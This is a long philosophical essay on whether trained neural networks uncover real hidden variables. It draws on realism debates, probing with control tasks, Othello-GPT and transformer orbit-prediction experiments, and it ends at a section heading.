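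The philosopher Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories, picked 40 at random, and found that scientists still accept 72% of the 40, have abandoned 15%, and are debating the rest. This is a fairer sample than Laudan's, but accepted theories can still be false. A similar survey in 1850 would have counted the ether among the accepted theories.

The ether case is relevant to networks even if the induction fails as a forecast about current science. Physicists used the ether to derive correct and surprising predictions, but it didn't exist. A variable inside a network could likewise help produce accurate predictions without corresponding to anything in the world. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2022) describes the standard realist reply, which is to claim truth only for the parts of a false theory that were "success fueling". Whether the ether itself was one of those parts is disputed.

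Van Fraassen's argument doesn't depend on this history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises constructive empiricists not to use the pessimistic induction, partly because van Fraassen rejects induction altogether.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford drew a different lesson from the past, which most philosophers know as the problem of unconceived alternatives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* lists it as Stanford's "New Induction".

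Scientists often come to believe a theory by ruling out every other explanation they have thought of. This works only if they have thought of the true explanation, and Kyle Stanford argued that they usually hadn't. In the eighteenth century, for example, the evidence for Newton's theory of gravity would have supported Einstein's just as well, but no one had conceived of curved space-time.

The argument is about scientists' ability to think of all the serious possibilities, so the realist has to show that today's scientists are better at this than their predecessors were. Saying that today's theories have better evidence behind them doesn't help much.

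This problem affects anyone who interprets a network. To work out what an internal number stands for, researchers compare it with quantities they know, such as speed, momentum and energy, and choose the one that fits best. If the network computes something nobody has a concept for, one of those quantities will still fit best. Training isn't limited to ideas people have already had, so a network might learn an alternative that no scientist had conceived, but researchers would still have to interpret it using the concepts they already have.

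### Prediction without any theory

Van Fraassen, Laudan and Kyle Stanford all assume that scientists have theories. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2017), the statistician Giles Hooker and the philosopher Cliff Hooker ask whether science needs them. They point out that learning algorithms produce "naked predictions", numbers that come with no account of what exists. A theory can predict only where scientists have managed to build one, but learning algorithms also work where the system is too complicated to follow or the data too vast to comprehend. So prediction looks more central to science than theory does, and perhaps science could do without theory.

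Weather forecasting shows that this is a serious possibility. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning* describes a set of 32 networks that researchers trained in 2021 to forecast four variables, including the temperature near the ground, across the globe. The networks were only slightly less accurate than a leading physics-based model, although the researchers had used almost no scientific knowledge about weather to build them.

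Hooker and Hooker think that anyone who wants science to aim at more than prediction should show that the further aim adds something valuable that prediction doesn't already provide. They consider the obvious candidates and find most of them inconclusive. For example, an interpretable theory is usually simpler than a network, but the network avoids commitment to hidden entities, which is also a kind of simplicity. A theory risks being wrong about what exists, but a network can also go wrong by missing an important input or having too few units.

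A theory also seems more efficient, because we can apply what we know about the force that holds our solar system together to any other solar system. Instrumentalists answer that, for practical purposes, we could always use the relation between inputs and outputs directly. A theory also lets us work out what could and couldn't happen, while data only record what did happen. They reply similarly that knowing what is possible makes prediction easier for people, but a machine that predicts well enough doesn't need it.

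They do see one possible exception. In some systems, a tiny change in conditions causes an abrupt change in the kind of behaviour, called a bifurcation. A simple formula for an animal population gives an example:

next year's population = r × this year's population × (1 − this year's population)

Here the population is a fraction of the largest possible one, and r measures how fast the animals breed. If r is 2.9, the population settles at about 0.66. If r is 3.2, it keeps alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. Someone who knows the formula can work out that the change happens at r = 3. If a network learned to predict the long-run population only from cases with r below 3, every population in its data would settle, and the data would contain no sign of the change.

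Hooker and Hooker argue that networks might fail here because computers round off numbers, whereas a bifurcation can depend on indefinitely small differences. They don't consider this argument final, and it seems weak. As they note, scientists who know the equations of a complicated system usually have to solve them numerically, so they face rounding errors too. The population example points to a more serious difficulty, which is that the data may come from only one side of the change.

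In the end they defend the search for hidden structure because they think that knowing what the world is made of and how it works has value in itself, whether or not it improves any prediction. Their examples include the great unifications of physics, such as the one of electromagnetism and mechanics that produced relativity. Many scientists would agree, but a reason to want a true account of hidden structure is not evidence that a successful network contains one.

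### What Newton would have found

Hooker and Hooker also imagine that Newton had been unable to work out the law of gravity but had a learning machine and plenty of astronomical data. He trains the machine, and then compares its internal states for different planets and moons. Would he find the inverse-square law, by which doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter? They think not. He would probably find a tangle of numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print, which the machine could use and he couldn't. (Researchers have since run real experiments of this kind on networks trained to predict orbits.)

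Hooker and Hooker call the hundreds of pages a representation of gravity that is inaccessible to us, so they don't conclude that the machine has no account of gravity. They then ask whether a Martian who is quite comfortable with all those pages has an interpretable theory. If the Martian does, interpretability depends on the reader, and the lack of a neat formula is evidence about human convenience, not about what the machine has learned.

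A realist could go further. If the hundreds of pages gave the same force as Newton's law for any two masses at any distance, they would be Newton's law in a terrible notation. If they agreed with it only for the planets and moons in the data, they would be something else, and the difference would show up when someone applied the machine to another star. We can find out which is the case by testing predictions about new systems, but not from the length of the printout.

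### Trusting a model on new cases

Those predictions raise a difficulty for instrumentalists, who have to say when we can trust a model on new cases. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits all observable phenomena, past, present and future, already goes beyond the evidence. The philosopher Gideon Rosen compared this hypothesis with the hypothesis that the theory fits all the phenomena observed so far. Today's evidence doesn't favour either one. So an instrumentalist who rejects atoms because the data fit other accounts equally well would, by the same reasoning, have no right to expect the next prediction to be correct. The chapter *Constructive empiricism* makes the related complaint that van Fraassen's book urged us to accept only that theories are empirically adequate, but gave no guide to which theories deserve this.

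This is a practical problem for networks, because many of them are not adequate everywhere. The network that recognized breast cancer did worse at a second hospital, and AI weather models did worse than a physics-based one on record-breaking weather. The most we can reasonably believe is that a given model predicts well for a certain kind of case, and someone has to specify which kind.

The realist can say that a model will work wherever the structure it represents is present. This is a good answer if we know what the model represents. We do know this for a physics-based weather model, and we have reason to think its equations of motion still hold in a heatwave hotter than any on record. But we usually don't know what a trained network represents, and until someone has worked that out, the realist's answer gives no practical guidance.

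Constructive empiricists can meanwhile test the network at a third hospital. They can also measure how far a new case lies from the training examples, as Pizzochero and Ratti did, and be more careful with distant ones. They can use the physicist's equations too, because accepting a theory includes relying on it to decide what to expect. If they expect those equations to keep holding for air, that is a belief about wind and temperature, which are observable.

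Naked prediction is a weaker position because it gives up theory and keeps only the network and its track record. Hooker and Hooker argue that a network's predictions converge on those of a true model as the data grow. But that helps only with the kinds of case the data cover, and people often want to rely on a model where data are scarce, as with a new drug or an unprecedented storm. We can't judge whether such a case is relevantly similar to the old ones without some idea of which similarities matter, and a track record alone doesn't provide that.

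### How little theory goes into a network

The argument that networks posit nothing starts from how people build them. Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, draw a contrast with the SIR model, which epidemiologists use to study how a disease spreads. The model divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and removed, by recovery or death (R), and gives the rate at which each number changes:

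dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β measures how readily the disease spreads, and γ is the share of infected people who recover or die each day. In a town of 1,000 people with 900 susceptible and 100 infected, a β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.1 give 45 new infections and 10 removals a day. Epidemiologists choose the variables and equations based on what they know about infection, so every symbol has a meaning before they use data to estimate β and γ.

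Termine and colleagues argue that building a network is mostly "theory-indifferent", meaning that the steps require no knowledge of the subject. A training program sets the weights by reducing error, whatever the data are about. Engineers choose the type of network largely by the format of the data. Someone who has trained a network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans could retrain it, perhaps with a few adjustments, to find arthritis in knee scans without learning anything about knees.

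Theory can still enter a model through the data, because scientists decide what to measure and how to classify it. Termine and colleagues call this "theory-infection". It should worry anyone who finds a familiar variable inside a network, because the variable may have come from the scientists who prepared the data. A weather network, for example, can pick up a quirk of a simulation.

### Whether the parts of a network mean anything

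Florian Boge thinks that a network's weights generally have no meaning if nobody gives them one. Scientists give meaning to the network's inputs and outputs, but its weights are just adjustable numbers, and the predictions would be equally good if no one ever interpreted them. Lacking meaning is different from being unrealistic. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, counters on a board move when too few of their neighbours are the same colour. Real cities are nothing like this, but we know what the counters and the moves stand for.

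Boge argues that a model is something people use to think about the world. A network isn't a person, so its numbers aren't a model until someone interprets them, and calling them one before then is a metaphor. One might object that researchers have found units in image networks that respond to edges or colours. Boge replies that researchers who interpret these units are building a new model of their own, with the network's help.

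This is persuasive as an account of what scientists mean by a model, but it doesn't settle whether a network uses a real variable. Whether some internal number tracks a ball's speed, and whether later layers use that number, are facts about the network that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. Boge can accept those facts and refuse to call the number a representation, but we could still ask the same question without using that word.

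Sullivan challenges the refusal itself. She adopts the philosopher James Nguyen's view that, to represent its target, a model needs a key that turns facts about the model into true claims about the target, but doesn't need to resemble it. Anyone who knows that the colours in a photograph of Barack Obama have been inverted can learn the same things from it as from the original, even though it looks less like him. Schelling's board represents cities because its inevitable segregation translates into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have mild preferences about their neighbours is susceptible to segregation.

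A network can work in the same way. One network for recognizing skin cancer shrinks every photograph to 299 by 299 pixels and handles it as a list of numbers that looks nothing like a mole. Sullivan grants that many of the network's low-level parts may mean nothing. It is enough if an interpretability method can identify which features of the image mattered most and a key connects them to the disease. The result might be the claim that certain differences in pigment are possible signs of melanoma.

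Sullivan thinks that most networks, like many toy models, show only how something could happen until evidence from outside the model connects them to the target. A key such as "invert the colours" is short and works for any photograph. But if researchers had to adjust a key until it gave true claims, the knowledge would be in the key, not the network. Sullivan gives a good reason to think that networks can represent, but a realist would still need independent evidence that a particular variable is real.

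### Theory built into the architecture

Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that people who use networks normally read off the prediction without interpreting the networks' parts. With Schelling's model, by contrast, scientists learn about cities by reasoning about the counters. To explain what is missing, Kieval uses five conditions from the philosophers Khalifa, Millson and Risjord. On their account, a model represents its target scientifically if it justifies answers to questions about the target, and it must meet all five conditions to do so.

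| Condition | What it requires | Does a generic network meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | The conclusion follows from the model | Yes, the network calculates it |
| Characterization | Scientists interpret the model's parts using what they know about the target | No |
| Relevance | The model, so interpreted, can answer the question, with tolerable simplifications | Yes, through choices about design and data |
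| Measurement | Scientists can justify how they measured quantities and set values | Yes, through the choice of data and inputs |
| No defeaters | No fact refutes the conclusion or undermines its support | Depends on the case |

Kieval worries that the idea of representation would become trivial if we dropped characterization and counted any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another. Kieval also does not think that probes and interventions are enough, because they show what information a network uses. This explains the network but does not necessarily give scientists a representation of the world that they can reason with.

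Kieval's solution relies on theory built into the network's design. AlphaFold 2's developers designed it to make its estimated distances between amino acids respect the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Constraints like this don't specify what a particular internal number means. But because they fit what we know about proteins, Kieval argues, they give us some reason to think the network has learned genuine structure. Kieval calls this indirect characterization.

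### Whether theory has to come first

This can look circular, because a network's success seems to be a reason to believe in hidden structure only if we already had a theory of that structure. A generic network could then never justify belief in a variable that science had no theory of, whatever researchers found inside it.

The theory that goes in can be much weaker than what the network learns, so the reasoning isn't strictly circular. The triangle inequality holds for any three points in space and doesn't determine where any amino acid goes. But for the same reason it can't support very much, since a network could satisfy it perfectly and still have learned nothing about why proteins fold as they do.

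Termine and colleagues also challenge Kieval. They acknowledge that AlphaFold 2 is full of theory, but they treat it as an exception, since engineers commonly build accurate networks without any. So theory in the design can't explain accuracy in general. However, they mean accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the training data. A constraint that holds everywhere might be most useful outside that distribution. If Kieval is right, we might expect networks with well-chosen constraints to stay more accurate than generic ones on unfamiliar cases, which researchers can test.

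The requirement that theory come first is harder to defend. Kieval objects to generic networks because scientists have no established practice of interpreting their parts, but practices can change. Suppose researchers found a number inside a generic network, showed by intervention that the network uses it, and then measured a matching quantity in the laboratory. They would have interpreted part of the model using what they knew about its target, as characterization requires, but after training instead of before. Kieval makes a strong claim, that networks represent their targets only if their design encodes theory, and a weaker one, that generic designs give less support for conclusions about the target. The weaker claim is easier to accept, and it allows that a generic network could reveal something new.

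Van Fraassen could accept even a success of that kind without believing in the new quantity. If the quantity could be detected only with instruments, the laboratory measurement would show that the instruments give the readings we should expect if it existed, and he would take that as evidence of empirical adequacy. Most scientists would think the measurement had settled the matter, as most did when Perrin measured Avogadro's number.

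## Intermediate positions: believe only the structure, or only what can be manipulated

Some philosophers believe only part of what a successful theory says about the unobservable. Structural realists believe what it says about how things are related, but not what it says those things are. Entity realists believe in things that scientists can use as tools, even if the theories about them turn out to be wrong. Both groups had theories and laboratories in mind, so applying their views to a trained network takes some work.

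### What survived the ether

The philosopher John Worrall brought structural realism into the modern debate in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he wanted a position that respected both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction. His example was Fresnel's theory of light, which succeeded even though the ether doesn't exist.

Fresnel treated light as a vibration in an elastic solid ether, and he had equations for how much of it a surface reflects. Suppose a ray hits a pane of glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside the glass at an angle r. Ignoring signs, the amplitude of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the incoming one, is

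sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

if the light vibrates parallel to the glass, and

tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

if it vibrates in the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays. If i is 45°, then r is about 28° in ordinary glass, and the fractions are 0.30 and 0.09. A wave's energy depends on the square of its amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9% of the light that vibrates parallel to it and less than 1% of the light that vibrates in the other direction.

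Fresnel took the amplitude of a light wave to be the distance that particles of the ether moved. In Maxwell's theory it is the strength of an electric field, but the same equations follow. Physicists later gave up the ether and kept the equations. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, which would explain his success without requiring an ether. Few changes of theory leave the old equations this intact. Newton's law of gravity, for example, holds only as an approximation in Einstein's theory.

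If all the balls in the rolling-ball network's training data weighed the same, an internal number that rises with a ball's speed would also rise with its momentum. A researcher who calls the number "speed" is adding a label that isn't in the network. A structural realist would drop the label and believe only that the ball has some quantity related to its past and future positions in the same way that the internal number is related to the network's inputs and outputs.

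It's unclear how many machine-learning researchers think this way. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, searched the literature on what networks represent, narrowed 27 papers to five, and classified the philosophical position implicit in each. Three treated structure as something people impose on experience to organize and predict it, and none counted as structural realist. But five papers are too few to show much about a field, and Culcu classified them alone. Some of the evidence is also irrelevant. Culcu cites a remark in Zachary Lipton's essay on interpretability, that people want explanations when a model's training objective doesn't match their real goals, as a sign that Lipton thinks structure is imposed, but a structural realist could agree with that remark.

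### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell defended an earlier structural realism in 1927, holding that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. The mathematician Max Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that this amounts to knowing almost nothing about it.

Two systems have the same structure if we can pair up their members so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Newman's example is a map of who knows whom, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group of people, although being joined by a line on paper is nothing like knowing someone.

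Suppose that Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Cat, Cat knows Dan, Dan knows Ann, and no other two of them know each other. The structure is a ring. We can define a relation with the same structure on a spoon, a shoe, a piano and the Moon by listing the pairs it holds between: spoon and shoe, shoe and piano, piano and Moon, Moon and spoon. We could do the same with any four things, so if we learn only that some relation arranges four things in a ring, we learn nothing except that there are four of them. Newman's general point is that any collection with the right number of members has relations with any structure you like.

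Newman finds that genuine relations are too easy to come by, even if we dismiss relations defined by a list as fake. If four events are named a, α, β and γ, the relation "named by letters of different alphabets" links a to each of the others and links no other pair. This relation is more than a list, but it is trivial. Russell's defender would then have to say that science discovers the structure of important relations. But we can't judge a relation's importance if we know only which things it links.

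Newman answered the objection by admitting that we know at least one relation directly, such as two events being next to each other in space and time. Knowing the world's structure with respect to that relation is substantial knowledge. Lutz (2017) argues in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* that how strong the objection is depends on how we read Russell. If we know only that some relations or other have a certain structure, we know only how many things there are, but we know a great deal if we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between things, even without knowing which things they are.

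### Probes that can read almost anything

A similar problem affects probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. We could then conclude from an R² close to 1 that the input determines the quantity and that the network has kept the information, but not that the network has computed the quantity.

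The parallel with Newman isn't exact, because researchers test probes on new examples. If we gave every ball a random number, no probe could predict the number for a ball it hadn't seen. But a flexible probe can find a real regularity that the network hasn't computed. Given a ball's last two positions in some scrambled form, the probe could learn to unscramble and subtract them, and the researcher would credit the network with a calculation the probe had done.

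Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. They tested probes that read each word's part of speech from its internal representation in ELMo, a network trained on text. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to recognize the word and memorize its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

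A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right, but it also got 92.8% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26 points. Considering selectivity can also change which part of a network looks most informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. They may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes words easier to tell apart.

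Newman wrote that even if someone could define a class of respectable relations, they would still need evidence that relations in that class don't generate every possible structure. A control task provides such evidence for a class of probes, although a linear probe that gets 71% of random tags right is still memorizing a lot.

The check has a weakness, because the control score depends on the network as well as on the probe's ability to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a network with random weights, and accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods. Selectivity therefore describes a probe and a representation together. Researchers still use it, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

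Researchers could apply the same check to scientific models, because many of them deal with a small set of recurring parts. Suppose a probe reads each atom's electronegativity (how strongly it attracts electrons) from a materials model. Researchers could assign each chemical element a random value and train the probe on those values instead. If it did equally well, the network might be encoding only which element each atom is, and the probe might have memorized the electronegativity of each element.

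### If you can spray them

The philosopher Ian Hacking approached realism through experiments instead of theories. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he describes a friend's search for quarks, particles whose electric charge is a fraction of an electron's. The experimenters suspended a superconducting ball of niobium in a magnetic field and gradually changed its charge. If the charge passed from negative to positive at a third of an electron's charge instead of at zero, there was a loose quark on the ball. Hacking's friend told him that they sprayed the ball with electrons to lower its charge, or with positrons, which are positively charged, to raise it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

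The experiment was about quarks, and its result was uncertain, but it used electrons as equipment. In Hacking's view, electrons are no longer hypothetical once we understand enough of what they do to build devices that use them to affect other parts of nature. We can believe in electrons without believing any particular theory about them.

The philosopher Dudley Shapere objected that Hacking treated things we can't interfere with as things we can't use. Astronomers can't alter a distant star, but they can use its light to study the gas that the light passes through. Other critics think Hacking's test is too easy to pass, because people can seem to manipulate something successfully while being wrong about what it is.

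Intervening on a feature inside a network looks a lot like spraying electrons, because in both cases researchers change one thing to produce a predictable effect on another. They have steered several scientific models this way. But when they add two-thirds to an internal number in the ball network, only the network's prediction changes. By Hacking's standard, this kind of control is a good reason to believe in the feature, which is a pattern of numbers in a computer, but not yet a reason to believe that the ball has a corresponding quantity.

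To meet Hacking's test in full, researchers would have to experiment outside the computer. Suppose a network that predicts how well enzymes withstand heat uses a feature, X, that matches nothing in the textbooks. Researchers turn X up, choose an amino acid sequence that gives the higher value, make the enzyme, and find that it withstands heat as predicted. That would be impressive, but they physically changed only the sequence, and X might be just a useful score for sequences.

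They would have a stronger case if they could detect X in real enzymes without the network, and change it in more than one way, perhaps by different mutations or by altering the surrounding solution. If equal changes in X had the same effect however they were made, it would be hard to attribute the effect to the sequence alone. The last step would be to use X as a tool, like the electrons, for something the network was never trained to predict, such as controlling how enzymes stick to a surface.

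Nobody can adjust the core of a hurricane, so a weather model's variable for it would fail Hacking's test even if the variable were real. Shapere's standard seems better for such cases. If forecasters could measure the variable independently and use it to learn about something else, that should count as a reason to believe in it.

### Whether the parts of a network represent anything

To believe in a hidden variable, we have to be able to pick it out. That is a problem if, as Eamon Duede argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, we have good reason to think that the network as a whole represents its target, but not that its individual parts do. Duede compares networks to highly idealized models, which have many parts that don't correspond to anything specific in the target.

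One of Duede's examples is ElemNet, which Dipendra Jha and colleagues trained to predict the heat that a material releases or absorbs when it forms from its elements. They observed that early layers grouped elements by their place in the periodic table and later layers reflected interactions between elements, and took this as a sign that the network had learned chemistry. Duede objects that this conclusion assumes that layers represent chemical facts. Each layer transforms the one before it, so it represents at most that earlier layer, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard is a picture of the painting.

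Duede also considers the case where a network's representations are fully distributed, so that every weight helps to represent everything. In that case, only the function as a whole represents anything. Retraining the network, or adding one example to its training data, could change what every unit contributes, so any meaning we gave to a single unit would be an accident of training.

This is a good argument against labelling single units, but it doesn't rule out believing in structure. If we rotate a map, every town gets new coordinates while the distances between towns stay the same. Retraining might likewise change every unit and preserve the relations between the patterns for different inputs. This can be tested, and researchers have measured how far separately trained networks agree. Interventions can also test the fully distributed view. If changing a network's internal representation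 along one direction shifts one predicted quantity and leaves the others alone, that quantity isn't spread evenly over the whole representation.

### Real regularities in unfamiliar variables

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, is more optimistic about the parts. Freeborn argues that a system understands a property of a target if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorizing examples, stable "bridge principles" connect that model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive the property. Understanding is structural when the relations that matter in the target have counterparts in the model, even if the model leaves out the rest of the target.

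The bridge principles for the ball network would include the rules for turning measured positions into inputs and for turning outputs into predicted positions. Freeborn requires people to fix such rules before using the system, rather than choose them afterwards to make it look successful. This deals with part of Newman's objection, because nobody is then free to choose whichever relation produces the desired structure. An internal number is tied to the ball through inputs and outputs whose meaning we already know.

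Freeborn trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 110 + 5 makes 2. It saw 60% of all the pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right but did badly on the rest for a long time, then its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly 100%. By then its scores depended mainly on the sum of the two numbers, as they should. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a similar network adds by rotation, treating numbers as angles on a circle. That procedure has the structure of clock addition, but it isn't how most people would add.

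Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. Probes with a hidden layer could still recover the contents of each square from the network's internal state with an error rate of about 2%, while similar probes failed on a network with random weights. When the researchers edited the internal state so that the probe read a different board, the predicted moves shifted towards those that were legal on the new board, even when that board could never occur in a game.

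Li and colleagues had looked for representations of discs as black or white. Nanda later found that the network more naturally represents each disc as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the next player. The two descriptions contain the same information if you know whose turn it is, but a black disc's label switches between "mine" and "theirs" with every move. With the new labels, even linear probes could read the board accurately.

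Freeborn calls this kind of mismatch symbolic misalignment. It is one part of the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that networks often track real regularities, but in variables that don't match the target's natural ones and through a patchwork of rules that each work locally. If the hypothesis is right, a failed probe doesn't show that a network lacks the structure, because the researchers may have looked for it under the wrong description.

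That could become an excuse for any failure. To avoid this, we need a test that doesn't depend on finding the right description, and Freeborn offers one. If a network tracks a property, its prediction should stay roughly the same when we change things that don't affect the property. For instance, a model that tracks how proteins fold shouldn't change its prediction when we rotate the coordinate system.

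The Othello and clock examples also leave out the hardest step, which is recognising structure without knowing beforehand what to look for. The researchers already knew that the game has a board and that addition has a rule, so they had something to compare the network with. For Freeborn, describing real systems as structures is a modelling choice. Freeborn doesn't claim that the world is made of structure, so an anti-realist could accept the whole account.

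### What each position leads us to expect

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is compatible with any result about what is inside a network. The other positions are easier to compare with evidence, at least if we state them as strong claims.

| Position | What we should expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific realism, applied to hidden variables | Accurate networks contain and use quantities that independent evidence shows to be real | Accurate networks that use no such quantities |
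| The view that networks posit nothing | Internal variables have no consistent meaning and fail independent checks | A laboratory measures a quantity that researchers first found in a network |
| Structural realism | Separately trained networks agree on relations, even if their units differ | Equally accurate networks with quite different relations |
| Entity realism | Researchers can change a real variable in the laboratory and use it to produce new effects | Something proves real although nobody can manipulate it |
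| Fully distributed representation | Changing one part of the representation disturbs many unrelated predictions | A change that shifts one quantity and leaves the rest alone |
| Fractured understanding | Probes for textbook variables often fail until someone finds a better description, and accuracy is patchy on unfamiliar cases | Most networks use one compact rule in textbook variables |

Agreement between networks is the hardest of these observations to interpret. Culcu suggests that different designs should converge if networks discover real patterns. But networks trained on the same simulation could also converge on its mistakes, so agreement is stronger evidence of real patterns when the networks differ in training data as well as design.

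## Does accurate prediction require learning the underlying law? The planetary orbit experiments

Planetary orbits are a good place to test these expectations because we already know the law behind them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He could predict the planets' positions precisely but couldn't explain why they moved as they did. Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. A network that predicts orbits might have learned Newton's force law, Kepler's ellipses, or something that matches neither. Hooker and Hooker imagined a Newton with a learning machine and guessed that he would find only a tangle of numbers. Several groups have now trained real networks on orbits and looked inside them.

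### Two ways to find a planet's next position

Suppose we record a planet's position at equal intervals of time, Δt. If no force acted on it, it would repeat its last displacement, so its next position would be twice the current one minus the previous one. Gravity bends the path, which adds one more term:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration points towards the star and has size GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the star's mass and r is the distance between star and planet. Suppose the orbit is circular with radius 1, in units where GM is 1, and Δt = 0.2. The planet was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). Its acceleration is (−1, 0), so the formula gives its next position as (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Without the acceleration term, the formula would give a first coordinate of 1.0199.

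The other route uses the shape of the orbit. If the star is at (0, 0), every point (x, y) on the ellipse satisfies

r + e₁x + e₂y = p

where e₁, e₂ and p are constants. The arrow (e₁, e₂) points towards the planet's closest approach, and its length is the eccentricity, which measures how elongated the ellipse is. Each observed position gives one equation, so three positions fix the three constants. If a planet passes through (1, 0), (0, 1.5) and (−3, 0), its distances from the star are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the equations are 1 + e₁ = p, 1.5 + 1.5e₂ = p and 3 − 3e₁ = p. The solution is e₁ = 0.5, e₂ = 0 and p = 1.5.

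We also need to know how far along the ellipse the planet will move. Kepler's second law says that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so we can use the area swept in the last time step to find how far the planet moves in the next. This method gives the planet's exact position without using a force or the star's mass.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

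In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planetary position from the ones before it. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated each bin's number as a token, the equivalent of a word. The network had 109 million weights and trained on 20 billion tokens.

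The model predicted planets' positions very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To find out whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues invented a test called the inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle on when the data leave several open. In Newtonian mechanics, everything about a planet's future motion depends on its state, meaning its position and velocity relative to the star and the two masses. If the network sorts orbits by their state, then after seeing a few values of some new quantity that depends on the state, it should extend that quantity to other orbits in a sensible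 way. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take 100 orbits and pick one moment from each.
2. Give each moment a made-up label, computed as a weighted sum of the six numbers in its state. The weights are random.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples, which means training it further so that it outputs the labels.
4. Repeat with new labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Run every copy on the same new orbits, and measure how close its predictions are for each pair of inputs.
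6. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly, and compare.

No single answer is correct for the new orbits, because many functions fit the 100 examples. But if two inputs have nearly the same state, the oracle gives them nearly the same prediction whatever the labels were, and a network that relied on the state would do the same. The transformer instead gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

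Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. They first used the planets of our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data, and the predicted arrows were poor. They then used about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of predictions and got five different laws. One was

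F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

where m₁ is the planet's mass. Three of the five didn't mention distance at all. We shouldn't think of these formulas as laws stored inside the network, since symbolic regression always returns something, even when no simple formula fits. But the search itself worked, because the predictions of a model with access to the true state led it to Newton's law all five times.

This test may have been too hard. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a light planet and one ten times heavier follow nearly the same path around a star. The force on the heavier one is ten times larger, but training only on paths does not require a network to represent that difference. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces on each planet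 so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses, and the network still failed. They then trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. It gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong. So the missing masses explain at most part of the failure.

The program that simulated the original solar systems didn't calculate forces either. It found each planet's position by solving Kepler's equation, which relates time to position along an elliptical orbit. A network could therefore have reproduced the training data perfectly without calculating forces.

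Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, where the state is the board. Their transformer picked legal moves 99.9% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on 100 examples of randomly labeled boards and scored it from 0 (no better than chance) to 1. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no prior training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves, which suggests it had learned little beyond what it needed to choose a move.

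This is compatible with Kenneth Li and colleagues reading the board from Othello-GPT, since a network can contain information that it doesn't rely on when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues' results show that the information was useful. When they trained networks to predict whether black or white had more tiles, the transformer already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one trained from scratch.

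### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

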